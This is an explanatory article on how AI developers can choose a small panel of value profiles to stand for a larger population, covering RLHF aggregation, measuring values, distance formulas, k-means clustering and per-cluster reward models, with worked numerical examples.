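# Choosing a small set of value profiles to represent a population

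## What a representative panel of value profiles is

A representative panel of value profiles is a small set of records, each describing what one real or constructed person values or prefers, that stands in for a much larger population when someone builds or runs an AI system. Such panels are useful because people disagree about how an AI system should answer, and developers can't ask everybody about every answer. Opinion polls, juries and parliaments are older ways of letting a few people stand for many. Most current work on these panels belongs to *pluralistic alignment*, the branch of AI research aimed at preserving differences between people's values instead of averaging them away.

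### Why not one reward function, or one for each person

A large language model first learns to predict text. Most developers then adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. Annotators rank alternative answers. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then fits a *reward function*, which scores an answer to a given prompt, and finally trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers. In the usual statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's, so equal scores mean even odds.

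Suppose 12 people each have a score for how much caution they want in an AI system's answers. Four people score 0, four score 1, two score 95 and two score 105. The average is about 34, and nobody scores within 30 points of it.

If all 12 people choose between a blunt answer and a heavily hedged one, the eight at 0 and 1 choose the blunt answer and the other four choose the hedged one. A single reward function fitted to these choices scores the blunt answer higher by ln 2, about 0.69, because that gap corresponds to a two-thirds chance of being chosen. The gap would be the same if all 12 people mildly preferred the blunt answer and each chose it two times out of three, so we can't tell from the score whether the population is divided or shares a mild preference.

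Training can then magnify the lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 5, the blunt answer ends up 2^5 = 32 times as likely as the hedged one, so the third of the population that prefers hedged answers gets them about 3% of the time.

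With more than two answers, a pooled reward function behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, it ranks each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people can tolerate over answers that some love and others hate. That may be a good compromise, but the developer has adopted it without deciding to.

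The opposite extreme is to give every individual their own reward function. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dismisses this as computationally prohibitive for millions of people. There is also too little data, since a typical user supplies only a handful of judgments. Some researchers would not want full personalisation even if it were feasible. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps its set of reward functions small partly to avoid echo chambers.

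A small set may also be enough. For each pair of answers, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues compare the share of annotators who prefer the first answer with the share of reward functions that score it higher. They prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε can bring the average squared difference between these shares down to ε, regardless of the population's size. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about twice as many reward functions.

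### Profiles, seats and weights

The *population* is the n people the panel represents. A developer has to specify who they are, because a product's users, a country's residents and a dataset's annotators can hold quite different views.

A *value profile* records what one person values or prefers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) represents each person as a vector of 19 numbers, one for each value in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The numbers come from a questionnaire in which 959 Americans rated how much they resembled the person described in each of 57 items. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses text instead. A language model takes some of a person's past ratings and generates a plain-language description of the values that would explain them. A profile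 can also be a ranking of candidate answers or a reward function, which also encodes one set of preferences.

These forms are not interchangeable. A ranking records only what people chose, and two people can rank answers identically for opposite reasons. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. So a "value profile" in this literature may be only a list of choices.

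The *panel* is a set of k profiles, where k is usually far smaller than the population size n. Each place on the panel is a *seat*. The *seat threshold*, n/k, is the number of people who together can claim one seat. With three seats for the 12 people above, the threshold is four.

Each seat on the panel counts equally. A developer can instead give the profiles *weights* that sum to 1, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues do, so that one profile stands for 40% of the population and another for 5%. With k equal seats, a profile's share must be a multiple of 1/k, and a profile gets a larger share by filling several seats. Halpern, Liu and colleagues therefore let several seats hold the same profile, so if everyone in the population agreed, all k profiles would be identical. They also allow profiles that match nobody in the population.

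Choosing a panel's members does not determine how a system should answer when they disagree. Suppose two profiles are blunt and one is cautious. A majority vote makes every answer blunt. A system that picks one profile at random for each answer is cautious a third of the time, and a system that shows both answers leaves the choice to the reader. Coyne therefore treats selecting annotators and aggregating their judgments as separate design decisions, and warns that one can undo the other. If a developer recruits annotators for the range of harms they can recognise and then averages their ratings, the result loses that range.

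### Three uses of a panel

A panel can act as a jury that votes on individual answers or posts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for deciding whether online comments are toxic. The operator assigns seats to groups, for instance six men and six women spread evenly over four ethnic groups. A model trained on past labels predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages.

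Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors that a large toxicity dataset supplies by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but that figure does not measure whether the new classifications were better. A model predicted each juror's ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

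A developer can also train a separate model for each profile. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe three ways to run such a set. The system can query every model and either display the answers side by side or merge them into a consensus statement; it can give each user the model that best fits a stated preference; or it can pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the profiles' weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) models users as putting different weights on the same few reward dimensions. It selects a small portfolio of models that includes a near-optimal option for every possible weighting, and proves an upper bound on the portfolio's size. How common an outlook is matters much less here than it does for a jury, because a rare outlook only needs to be available when users get the model that suits them. If the system picks at random instead, the profiles'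 weights determine how often users encounter that outlook.

The least visible use of a panel is to filter whose feedback enters training. Every developer who uses RLHF has such a panel, intentionally or not, made up of the annotators whose ratings are kept. Coyne recounts that OpenAI gave a "soft" rejection to prospective annotators for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

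Filters can have large effects even when their purpose is only to remove noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, worked with two feedback datasets and found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many ratings express no real preference, which is a reasonable case for some filtering. But it doesn't justify filtering by agreement with the developer, which removes consistent dissenters along with careless raters. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of filtering was used. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found a statement about demographic diversity in "certain" data work for Google's Gemini models, but nothing on whether Google filtered the preference data.

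### What "represent" can mean

The word "representative" has several meanings, even in statistics. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find it used for what is typical, for a proportionate match between sample and population, and for coverage or inclusiveness. A panel can be representative in one of these senses but not another. For example, Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept 152 of their 959 respondents, eight for each of the 19 values, choosing profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. The resulting panel covers the range of value priorities in the sample but doesn't show how common each one is. It is suitable for testing whether a method works for unusual people, but it would be badly skewed as an electorate.

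The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains how each would assess a representative. On the *descriptive* view, representatives stand for people by resembling them and are judged by how accurate the resemblance is. On the *substantive* view, they act on people's behalf and are judged by whether the outcomes serve those people's interests. The *formalistic* view concerns how representatives obtained their position and whether constituents can punish them, but it sets no standard for how well they do the job. On the *symbolic* view, representation depends on whether the people represented accept the representative.

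A value profile fits awkwardly into this scheme because it can resemble someone but cannot act for them. Only the system that uses the profile can act, so a test of substantive representation has to look at the answers people receive. Close resemblance does not guarantee good answers, since a panel that matches the population in every respect still serves a minority poorly if a majority vote settles every question. A constructed profile that matches nobody might also lead to answers that many people welcome.

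Authorisation is also a separate matter. The 959 respondents filled in a questionnaire, but nobody chose them to speak for other Americans. Some theorists hold that a lottery can give people the standing to represent others that usually comes from an election, which gives random selection an appeal beyond its statistical merits.

Coyne asks a parallel question about why a developer should heed annotators' judgments at all. On the *extension* model, annotators apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time for. The developer should then pick people who reproduce those preferences, and they need not resemble the public. On the *evidence* model, annotators help the developer find something out. Expertise matters if the question is factual, such as whether a medical dosage is correct, but the pool should mirror the community if the question is what that community finds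 offensive. On the *authority* model, annotators form a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer reason to comply even when the developer disagrees. Coyne thinks they can have such authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer consents to it.

This distinction helps explain what is wrong with a given filter. Rejecting annotators who disagree with the developer is sensible when their role is extension, but self-defeating when it is authority. Coyne would use extension for matters of style and authority for political controversies. Coyne classifies jury learning as authority, but in that system a moderator decides which groups get seats. If the moderator favours groups that are often targets of abuse, the jury may be wise, but it is neither random nor proportionate, so its authority is doubtful by Coyne's conditions.

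Methods for building a panel differ in the kind of representation they are meant to achieve. The 12 people illustrate the differences well because the two larger groups are one point apart, the two smaller groups are ten points apart, and more than ninety points separate the larger groups from the smaller. Clustering is meant to fill the three seats so that everyone is close to some profile on the panel. Committee rules, which come from voting theory, are designed to ensure that any four people with enough in common have someone on the panel whom at least one of them approves. Weighting is meant to make each kind of person count in proportion to their share of the population, even when too many or too few of them took part. Survey researchers have long made such corrections. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and points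 out that developers can make the same corrections if they record who their annotators are.

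## Measuring values and deciding who is similar to whom

Each of the 12 people in the caution example already had a score. With real people, someone has to ask them questions, turn the replies into value profiles and choose a formula for the distance between two profiles. Every method of building a panel depends on those choices. The profiles are usually built from a value questionnaire, choices between AI answers, free text or demographic attributes.

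### Value questionnaires

The Schwartz questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for their 19-number profiles contains no questions about AI. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) quotes some of its items, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Respondents rate each item on a six-point scale, and the raw score for each value is the average of three items.

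Raw scores mislead because some people choose high numbers for everything. *AI and My Values* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to subtract a person's average over all 57 items from their score on each value. Suppose one respondent averages 5 overall and 5.5 on security, while another averages 3 overall and 3.5 on security. Both get a corrected security score of +0.5. The corrected profile shows what someone cares about more than other things, but not how much they care in general. If the second respondent really does care less about every value, rather than just choosing lower numbers, the correction hides that difference.

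The World Values Survey covers more topics, including religion, family life, immigration, redistribution and confidence in institutions. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used provisional data from its eighth wave, with 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. One item asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven value profiles using the other items, then compared how each group had answered this one. The favourable share ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, and most of the variation in opinion lay within the profiles. Sorting people into eleven profiles discards information, so the full set of answers would predict more than the profiles do. Even so, people's broad outlook on life predicts this opinion poorly. The best single predictor was a much more closely related belief, whether science and technology make the world better.

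General values can also fail to predict priorities in concrete situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in value questionnaires and state their priorities for specific dilemmas. The questionnaire answers only weakly predicted those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another.

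Poole and Jahanbakhsh deal with part of this problem by filtering the values for each query. A language model rates each value's relevance to the query as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply this rating by the user's score for the value and give the answering model only the two highest-scoring values. This brought answers closer to people's profiles than supplying all 19 values did. Two people who differ on many values may therefore be interchangeable for a question that involves only the values they share.

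### Choices between answers

People's choices between AI answers concern the behaviour a developer wants to adjust, and RLHF already collects them in large numbers. But each choice carries little information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a choice does not show why someone preferred an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were thinking of themselves or the public good. Yao and colleagues note that people also respond to fluency and style.

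People's choices can go against their stated aims. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied PRISM, a dataset of survey answers and AI conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants asked for truthfulness more than anything else, but in a sample of 50 conversations, the researchers found two in which the user picked the answer with the most errors.

Most people supply only a few choices. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out how much a few choices can reveal in a simple model. An embedding turns every possible answer into a list of d numbers, φ, and each person has a direction θ in the same space. The person's utility from an answer is θ · φ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The person prefers the first of two answers whenever θ · q is positive, where q is the first answer's φ minus the second's.

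One comparison per person is enough to find the average θ. The developer gives each person a randomly chosen direction q, records q if the person prefers the first answer and zero otherwise, and averages the results. Over all the directions a person could be given, the parts of q at right angles to θ cancel out, because each is as likely as its opposite, leaving a fixed multiple of θ. Averaging over the population therefore gives the same multiple of the average θ, which is enough to find the single answer with the highest average utility.

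Knowing what share of people prefer each option is not enough for choosing a panel. If half the population has direction θ and the other half has the opposite direction, every comparison splits people 50–50, whatever θ is. The data therefore look the same whether people disagree about caution or about humour.

A second comparison from each person resolves this kind of ambiguity. One round of choices couldn't show whether the 12 people were divided over hedging or shared a mild preference. Suppose everyone compares another pair of the same kind. If the population is divided, a third will choose the hedged answer both times, but if everyone has the same mild preference and chooses independently each time, only about a ninth will.

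Ge and colleagues prove the much more general result that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of θ. A single graded comparison, in which people report whether their preference exceeds a fixed strength, also determines it for almost any choice of that strength.

Even when the distribution can be determined in principle, estimating it can take many people. The number needed to estimate the average θ within an error of ε grows no faster than d/ε². Estimating the spread of opinion takes about as many people if each answers two comparisons, but finer features can require far more. One such feature is the fourth moment, which is sensitive to extreme views. With a ten-dimensional embedding, the proven bound for estimating it contains a factor of 10² if each person answers four comparisons. If each answers only two, that factor becomes 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion. These are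 upper limits, and better methods might need far fewer people.

The model also assumes that utilities are linear in the embedding and that the developer can produce a pair of answers differing in any direction. Even when both assumptions hold, the developer can learn from two comparisons that a third of the population is cautious, but not much about where any one person stands. This makes the method more useful for constructing profiles than for picking people for a panel. The developer also has to know which comparisons came from the same person, and preference datasets often don't record this.

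### Free text and embeddings

People can explain in free text much of what their choices between answers leave out. PRISM participants described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded the replies. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and others wanted facts that people don't like to hear. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% were in favour and 33% were against. Many people also attached conditions that they couldn't express by choosing between two answers, such as no abusive language unless the user requests it.

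However, the replies averaged only 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first. Nobody mentioned democracy, but that is weak evidence that nobody cares about it. Interpreting the replies also introduces error. Two human coders reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A developer can compare thousands of replies automatically by turning each into an embedding and measuring how close the embeddings are. Embeddings capture some of the structure of values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* reports that embeddings recover the dimensions of the Schwartz questionnaire about as well as human data do.

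Embeddings of value descriptions predict behaviour poorly, at least in AI models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to others. The similarity between embeddings of the values' descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with these effects. Embedding examples of behaviour worked considerably better, and the best representations, taken from the models' internal activations, reached 0.45. This is indirect evidence about people, but it is a reason not to equate similar wording with similar values. For example, "the AI should sound human" and "the AI should never sound human" express opposite values but differ by one word.

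### Demographic attributes

Demographic attributes are easy to collect and can often be compared with population totals from a census, but they describe people's circumstances and are only loosely connected to their values. In exploratory analyses of PRISM, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for a warm or friendly AI, and that people with postgraduate or professional degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Gaps of that size leave plenty of disagreement within each group.

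*ExpertIVS* (2026) used language models to simulate World Values Survey respondents and found that demographics added little once the model had a description of the person's values. Models guessed demographic attributes from these descriptions with low accuracy, ranging from 39.5% for Kenya to 59.2% for the United Kingdom. Poole and Jahanbakhsh likewise got better results from a few relevant values than from age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, though they scored answers against value profiles, which gave the values an advantage.

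### Distance formulas

Let p and c be two people's profiles, and let p_h and c_h be their entries for attribute h. The most flexible simple distance is a weighted sum of attribute gaps:

d(p, c) = Σ w_h · δ_h(p_h, c_h)

Here δ_h is the gap on attribute h, and w_h is its weight. For an unordered attribute such as region, the gap is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For an ordered attribute, it can be the number of steps between two categories divided by the maximum number of steps. With four age bands, neighbouring bands are 1/3 apart and the youngest and oldest are 1 apart.

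Euclidean distance, √Σ(p_h − c_h)², is straight-line distance. Squaring can make one large gap count for more than several moderate ones. Suppose one person differs from you by 3 on one value and agrees on another, while a second person differs from you by 2 on both. With equal weights, the first person is closer by the sum of gaps (3 versus 4), but the second is closer by Euclidean distance (about 2.8 versus 3).

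Cosine distance is 1 − (p · c)/(‖p‖‖c‖), where ‖p‖ is the length of p. It depends only on the angle between two profiles, which suits text embeddings and the corrected Schwartz scores, where the pattern of priorities matters more than their size. It would be useless for the caution scores, because the people at 1 and 105 would be at distance zero from each other, and those at 0 would have no defined distance from anyone.

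For rankings, the Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of items that two people put in opposite orders. The rankings ABCD and BACD disagree on one pair out of six. ABCD and ABDC also disagree on one pair, although people probably care more about their first choice than about their last.

The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of formula. Suppose the person with a caution score of 95 likes answers of 100 words, someone at 105 likes 300 words, and someone at 1 likes 120. If we measure length in words and add the two gaps, the distance from 95 to 105 is 10 + 200 = 210, and the distance from 95 to 1 is 94 + 20 = 114, so the cautious person's nearest neighbour is the blunt person at 1. If we measure length in hundreds of words, the distances become 12 and 94.2, and the two cautious people are nearest neighbours again, even though nobody's views have changed.

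Dividing each attribute by its range or standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't determine how much each attribute should count. The number of questions on a topic can unintentionally set its weight. Flanders and Nungsari's survey measures include 43 items on confidence in institutions and 4 on redistribution. Adding up the differences item by item would give institutions more than ten times as much influence on the distance as redistribution.

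Technical settings also affect who is grouped with whom. When Flanders and Nungsari changed the random seed or the number of neighbours in their method, the new groupings agreed with the original at only 0.43 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

### Which differences people care about

One way to set the weights is to ask people who they would feel represented by. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed UK respondents pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate on public questions. From each pair, respondents picked the candidate who would better represent them, "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns." Each description gave the candidate's gender, age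 group, type of area, ethnicity, disability status, education and region.

In the first survey, 1,151 people made five choices for a general-purpose assembly and five for an assembly on climate change. They also saw each general candidate's political party and each climate candidate's level of climate concern. In the second survey, 576 people made ten choices for a climate assembly and saw both party and level of concern for each candidate.

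The researchers randomised the candidates so that each attribute normally had an even chance of matching the respondent's own. This let them measure how much less often people chose a candidate who differed from them on one attribute, averaging over the other attributes. Party mattered most in the general task, and climate concern mattered most in the climate task that left party out. When candidates had both attributes, party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic attributes.

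Demographics still affected whom respondents chose. In the general task, respondents under 30 chose candidates from other age groups 21 percentage points less often than candidates from their own. A gender mismatch reduced selection by 12 points among women and 5 among men.

Kalayci and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of attribute gaps to 85% of the respondents and predicted the choices of the other 15%, averaging over 20 random splits. The table compares the weighted sum's accuracy with that of other rules. Random guessing would score 50%.

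| Prediction rule | General, party shown | Climate, concern shown | Climate, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute only | 63.4% | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| Number of matching attributes | 66.6% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Weighted sum of gaps | 72.5% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Flexible model | 73.8% | 77.7% | 71.0% |

The weighted sum beat a plain count of matches every time, so treating all attributes as equally important is a mistake. In the second survey, it reached 60.2% with demographics alone, 65.5% with party added, and 68.7% with both party and concern. Squaring the gaps didn't help. Some of the remaining error may come from qualities the profiles left out. When Kalayci and colleagues asked what else would matter, the most common suggestions were traits such as listening and openness.

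Another part of the error arises because distance is symmetric and the respondents' judgments were not. People who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred candidates like themselves to less concerned ones, but fairly concerned people had no comparable preference for fairly concerned candidates over more concerned ones. Supporters of different parties also viewed one another asymmetrically.

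Suppose one seat must represent two people, one very concerned and one fairly concerned. Under any symmetric distance, both are equally good choices. But the survey answers suggest that the fairly concerned person would accept the very concerned one more readily than the reverse, which makes the very concerned person the better choice.

These comparisons were exploratory, and ignoring the asymmetries may matter little in practice. The flexible model in the table allows for them by letting the appeal of each candidate attribute depend on the respondent's own. It improved on the weighted sum by only 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, using 224 to 280 coefficients instead of 8 or 9. A symmetric distance therefore seems tolerable on average, though its errors may repeatedly affect the same people.

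### Omitted attributes and demographic proxies

Kalayci and colleagues tested whether a panel that matches the population's mix of ages, regions and parties also roughly matches its mix of climate concern, which would help a developer who hasn't measured concern. They treated their 1,151 first-survey respondents as the population and drew 250 panels of 40 people by each of four methods. One method was a purely random draw. The other three used quotas, which kept the number of panel members in each category within one seat of its proportional share.

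The error on climate concern is half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's and the population's shares at each level of concern. This equals the fraction of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the population exactly. The mean error was 0.094 for random panels, or nearly four seats out of 40. With quotas on all seven demographic attributes it was 0.095, and adding party quotas lowered it only to 0.091. Adding quotas on climate concern itself lowered it to 0.035, or about one and a half seats.

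Party is related to concern, but too weakly to work well as a proxy for it. Their association was 0.261 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The square of this number, about 0.07, is roughly the share of the variation in concern that party accounts for. Fixing the party mix therefore removes about 7% of the random variance in a panel's concern levels, which reduces the typical error by only 3 or 4%, close to what the experiment found. By the same arithmetic, a proxy would need an association of about 0.87 to halve the error, and few demographic attributes have an association close to that with any value.

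The result held when the researchers varied panel size from 20 to 80 and loosened or tightened the quotas. Direct quotas on concern beat random selection in every feasible case, while demographic quotas had no consistent advantage, whether or not they included party.

Demographic quotas can still be worthwhile because they guarantee that particular groups are present. One respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability mattered for personal representation but wanted those groups included. However, a developer can't cite a panel's demographic match as evidence that it matches the population's values. If a value is likely to affect which answers people want from an AI system, the developer should ask about it directly and include it in the distance measure or the quotas.

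The experiment did not test whether proxies can correct for bias in who volunteers. Its panels came from the same pool that served as the population, so only chance could unbalance a random panel. When volunteers differ systematically from people who don't volunteer, correcting for demographics or party might remove some of the bias, but only to the extent that these attributes correlate with the relevant values.

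## Clustering people by their values

A developer who has a distance formula can fill a panel by sorting people into groups with similar values and giving each group a seat. Given the formula and the number of seats, a clustering algorithm finds the groups automatically, so the developer doesn't have to define them in advance.

### The k-means algorithm

The best-known clustering method, k-means, looks for the k centres that minimise this cost:

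cost = Σ_i min_j ‖p_i − c_j‖²

Here p_i is person i's profile and c_j is one of the centres. For each person, we take the distance to the nearest centre and square it, then add up the squares. The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, for instance the profiles of k random people.
2. Put each person in the cluster of the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its cluster, the centroid.
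4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

A group's average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to its members, so neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared distance, and the algorithm always stops.

For the 12 people with caution scores and three seats, the best k-means centres are 0.5, 95 and 105. The eight people at 0 and 1 are each half a point from their centre, so each adds a squared distance of 0.25, for a total of 2. Centres at 0, 1 and 100 would leave the four cautious people 5 points from theirs, adding 25 each, for a total of 100. So k-means gives one seat to the eight blunt people and two to the four cautious ones, even though each blunt group has four members, enough to meet the seat threshold.

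### Why four people get two seats

Suppose two groups have a and b members, everyone within a group agrees exactly, and the groups are a distance D apart. Making them share a centre adds ab/(a + b) × D² to the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises. For the blunt groups this is 2 × 1² = 2, and for the cautious groups it is 1 × 10² = 100. The cautious groups are half the size but ten times as far apart, and the formula squares the distance. Each blunt group would need more than 200 members before k-means gave it a separate centre. At exactly 200, with 400 blunt people and four cautious people in total, the two solutions tie.

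*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect with three groups of equal size. Group A is widely scattered and lies far from B and C, which are compact and close together. With three centres, k-means places two in A and one between B and C because of the high variance in A. If the groups were neighbourhoods and the centres were parks, a suburb would get two parks and two dense urban districts would share one.

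A single person can have the same effect. In another of their examples, two people hold one view, two others hold a slightly different view, and two loners are extremely far from everyone else. With three seats, the optimal solution gives each loner a seat and makes the other four people share the third. A survey respondent who ticked boxes at random or exaggerated on purpose could win a seat this way.

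Whether this is a fault depends on how the panel is used. If users choose among models trained for each centre, centres at 0.5, 95 and 105 serve them well, because everyone is within half a point of a centre. If the profiles vote, centres at 0, 1 and 100 would be much better.

Several related methods also assign each person to the nearest centre but minimise a different quantity. The k-medians method minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances, so distant people have less influence. The k-medoids method usually does the same but only allows actual members of the population as centres. It therefore works with any distance, including Kendall tau on rankings, where there may be no obvious average. The k-center method minimises the largest distance between any person and the nearest centre.

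| Method | Cost if the blunt groups share | Cost if the cautious groups share | Blunt group size at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| k-medians, k-medoids | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| k-center | 0.5 | 5 | never |

All four methods give the cautious people two seats. Using distances instead of squared distances makes group size matter more, but 38 blunt people would still share one seat while four cautious people held two. Under k-center, group size doesn't matter at all. Committee rules avoid this by starting from the number of people who can claim a seat.

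### Cluster sizes as weights

Giving the three centres one vote each reverses the majority preference. Eight of the 12 people prefer blunt answers, but two of the three centres are cautious. The centres' average score is about 67, compared with 34 for the population.

Weighting each centre by the number of people it represents fixes this. The centre at 0.5 gets a weight of 8/12, and the centres at 95 and 105 get 2/12 each. The blunt side then wins a weighted vote by two to one. The weighted average equals the population average, as it does for any k-means panel, because each centre is the average of its own cluster. A developer who needs equal seats could use six, with four copies of 0.5 and one each of 95 and 105.

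Weighting the profiles by cluster size restores each group's share of the population, but not the differences within a cluster. If a question divides people at 0 from people at 1, and a single profile at the centre between them represents both, the panel includes neither side, however much weight the developer gives that profile. Cluster sizes will also understate the number of cautious people if they were less likely to answer the survey.

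### Starting points and the number of clusters

The algorithm stops when steps 2 and 3 can't improve its solution, but a different solution may have a smaller total squared distance. If the starting centres are people at 0, 95 and 105, the people at 1 join the centre at 0, which moves to 0.5, and the total ends at 2. If the starting centres are at 0, 1 and 95 instead, the people at 105 join the centre at 95, which moves to 100. Everyone is then nearest to their own centre, so the algorithm stops with a total of 100. Of the 96 ways to pick three people with different scores as starting centres, 64 lead to this worse solution.

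Those 64 runs fail by the standard of k-means, but they produce the panel that gives every group of four like-minded people a seat. Random starting points tend to fall where there are more people, so a single run may, by luck, represent groups according to their size. Developers usually remove this luck by trying many starting points and keeping the result with the smallest total squared distance, or by using k-means++, which picks each new starting centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest one already picked. With the 12 people, k-means++ picks both 95 and 105 as starting centres about 98% of the time.

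Minimising the cost also doesn't settle how many seats to have, because the lowest cost keeps falling as k rises. For the 12 people, it is about 26,500 with one centre, 102 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four. The *elbow* method is to choose the point after which extra centres bring little improvement, which here suggests two.

The *silhouette* method uses two numbers for each person: a, their average distance to the rest of their own cluster, and b, their average distance to the nearest other cluster. It averages (b − a)/max(a, b) over everyone and selects the k with the highest average. The average is 0.97 for two clusters, just under 1 for three and exactly 1 for four, so this method selects four. The methods give different results because a one-point gap is tiny compared with the whole range of scores but large compared with the zero distance between members of a cluster who agree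 exactly.

Practical limits often determine the number of clusters, k. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, let whoever deploys the robots choose k. They point out that US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, so every additional control policy adds to this work.

### Mixture models and a reward function for each cluster

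A *mixture model* assumes that the population contains k types and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type, whereas k-means assigns each person to a single cluster. The standard fitting method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between two steps, as k-means does. It computes each person's probabilities from the current description of the types, then refits each type, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. The model also estimates how common each type is, so it provides both the profiles and their weights.

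Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a type that chooses the blunt answer 90% of the time, and the rest to a type that chooses it 20% of the time. Someone who chooses the blunt answer once has a 90% probability of belonging to the first type, because 0.6/(0.6 + 0.067) = 0.9. After a second blunt choice, the probability is 98%. The calculation suits preference data from RLHF because it doesn't require people to have judged the same answers.

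*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a similar idea to learn one reward function per cluster. It looks for the K reward functions that maximise

(1/N) Σ_i max_k Σ_j log P_k(choice j of person i)

where P_k is the probability that reward function k gives to the choice the person actually made. As in k-means, each person belongs to whichever centre fits best, but a centre is now a reward function and the fit depends on how well it predicts choices. This can change who gets a seat. The people at 95 and 105 are ten points apart, but if they make the same choice in every comparison, this method has no reason to separate them.

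*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward function for each cluster by EM but trains only one model. At each training step it finds the cluster whose reward function gives the model the lowest score, and adjusts the model to raise that score. Cluster size plays no part, so a cluster of two people counts as much as a cluster of eight. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that this treats the groups as having nothing in common, and instead estimates a shared set of features from everyone's data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer's reward with the typical rewards for that user's group, so that a group whose preferences are hard to satisfy still influences training. A common complaint about these methods is that they require a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) criticizes the computation needed to train several reward models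 and the instability that comes from balancing competing objectives.

Small clusters also pose a statistical problem, because a reward function fitted to a few people's judgments may mostly fit noise. Kim and colleagues therefore give everyone outside a cluster a small weight, ν, in fitting its reward function. This makes the estimate less noisy, but it also moves a small cluster's reward function towards the majority's preferences. Suppose ν is 0.1, a cluster has 50 of 1,000 people, and everyone supplies the same number of labels. The 950 outsiders then have a combined weight of 95, compared with 50 for the members. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, with few and noisy labels per user, the method did better than both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user on all three of the researchers' measures of social welfare.

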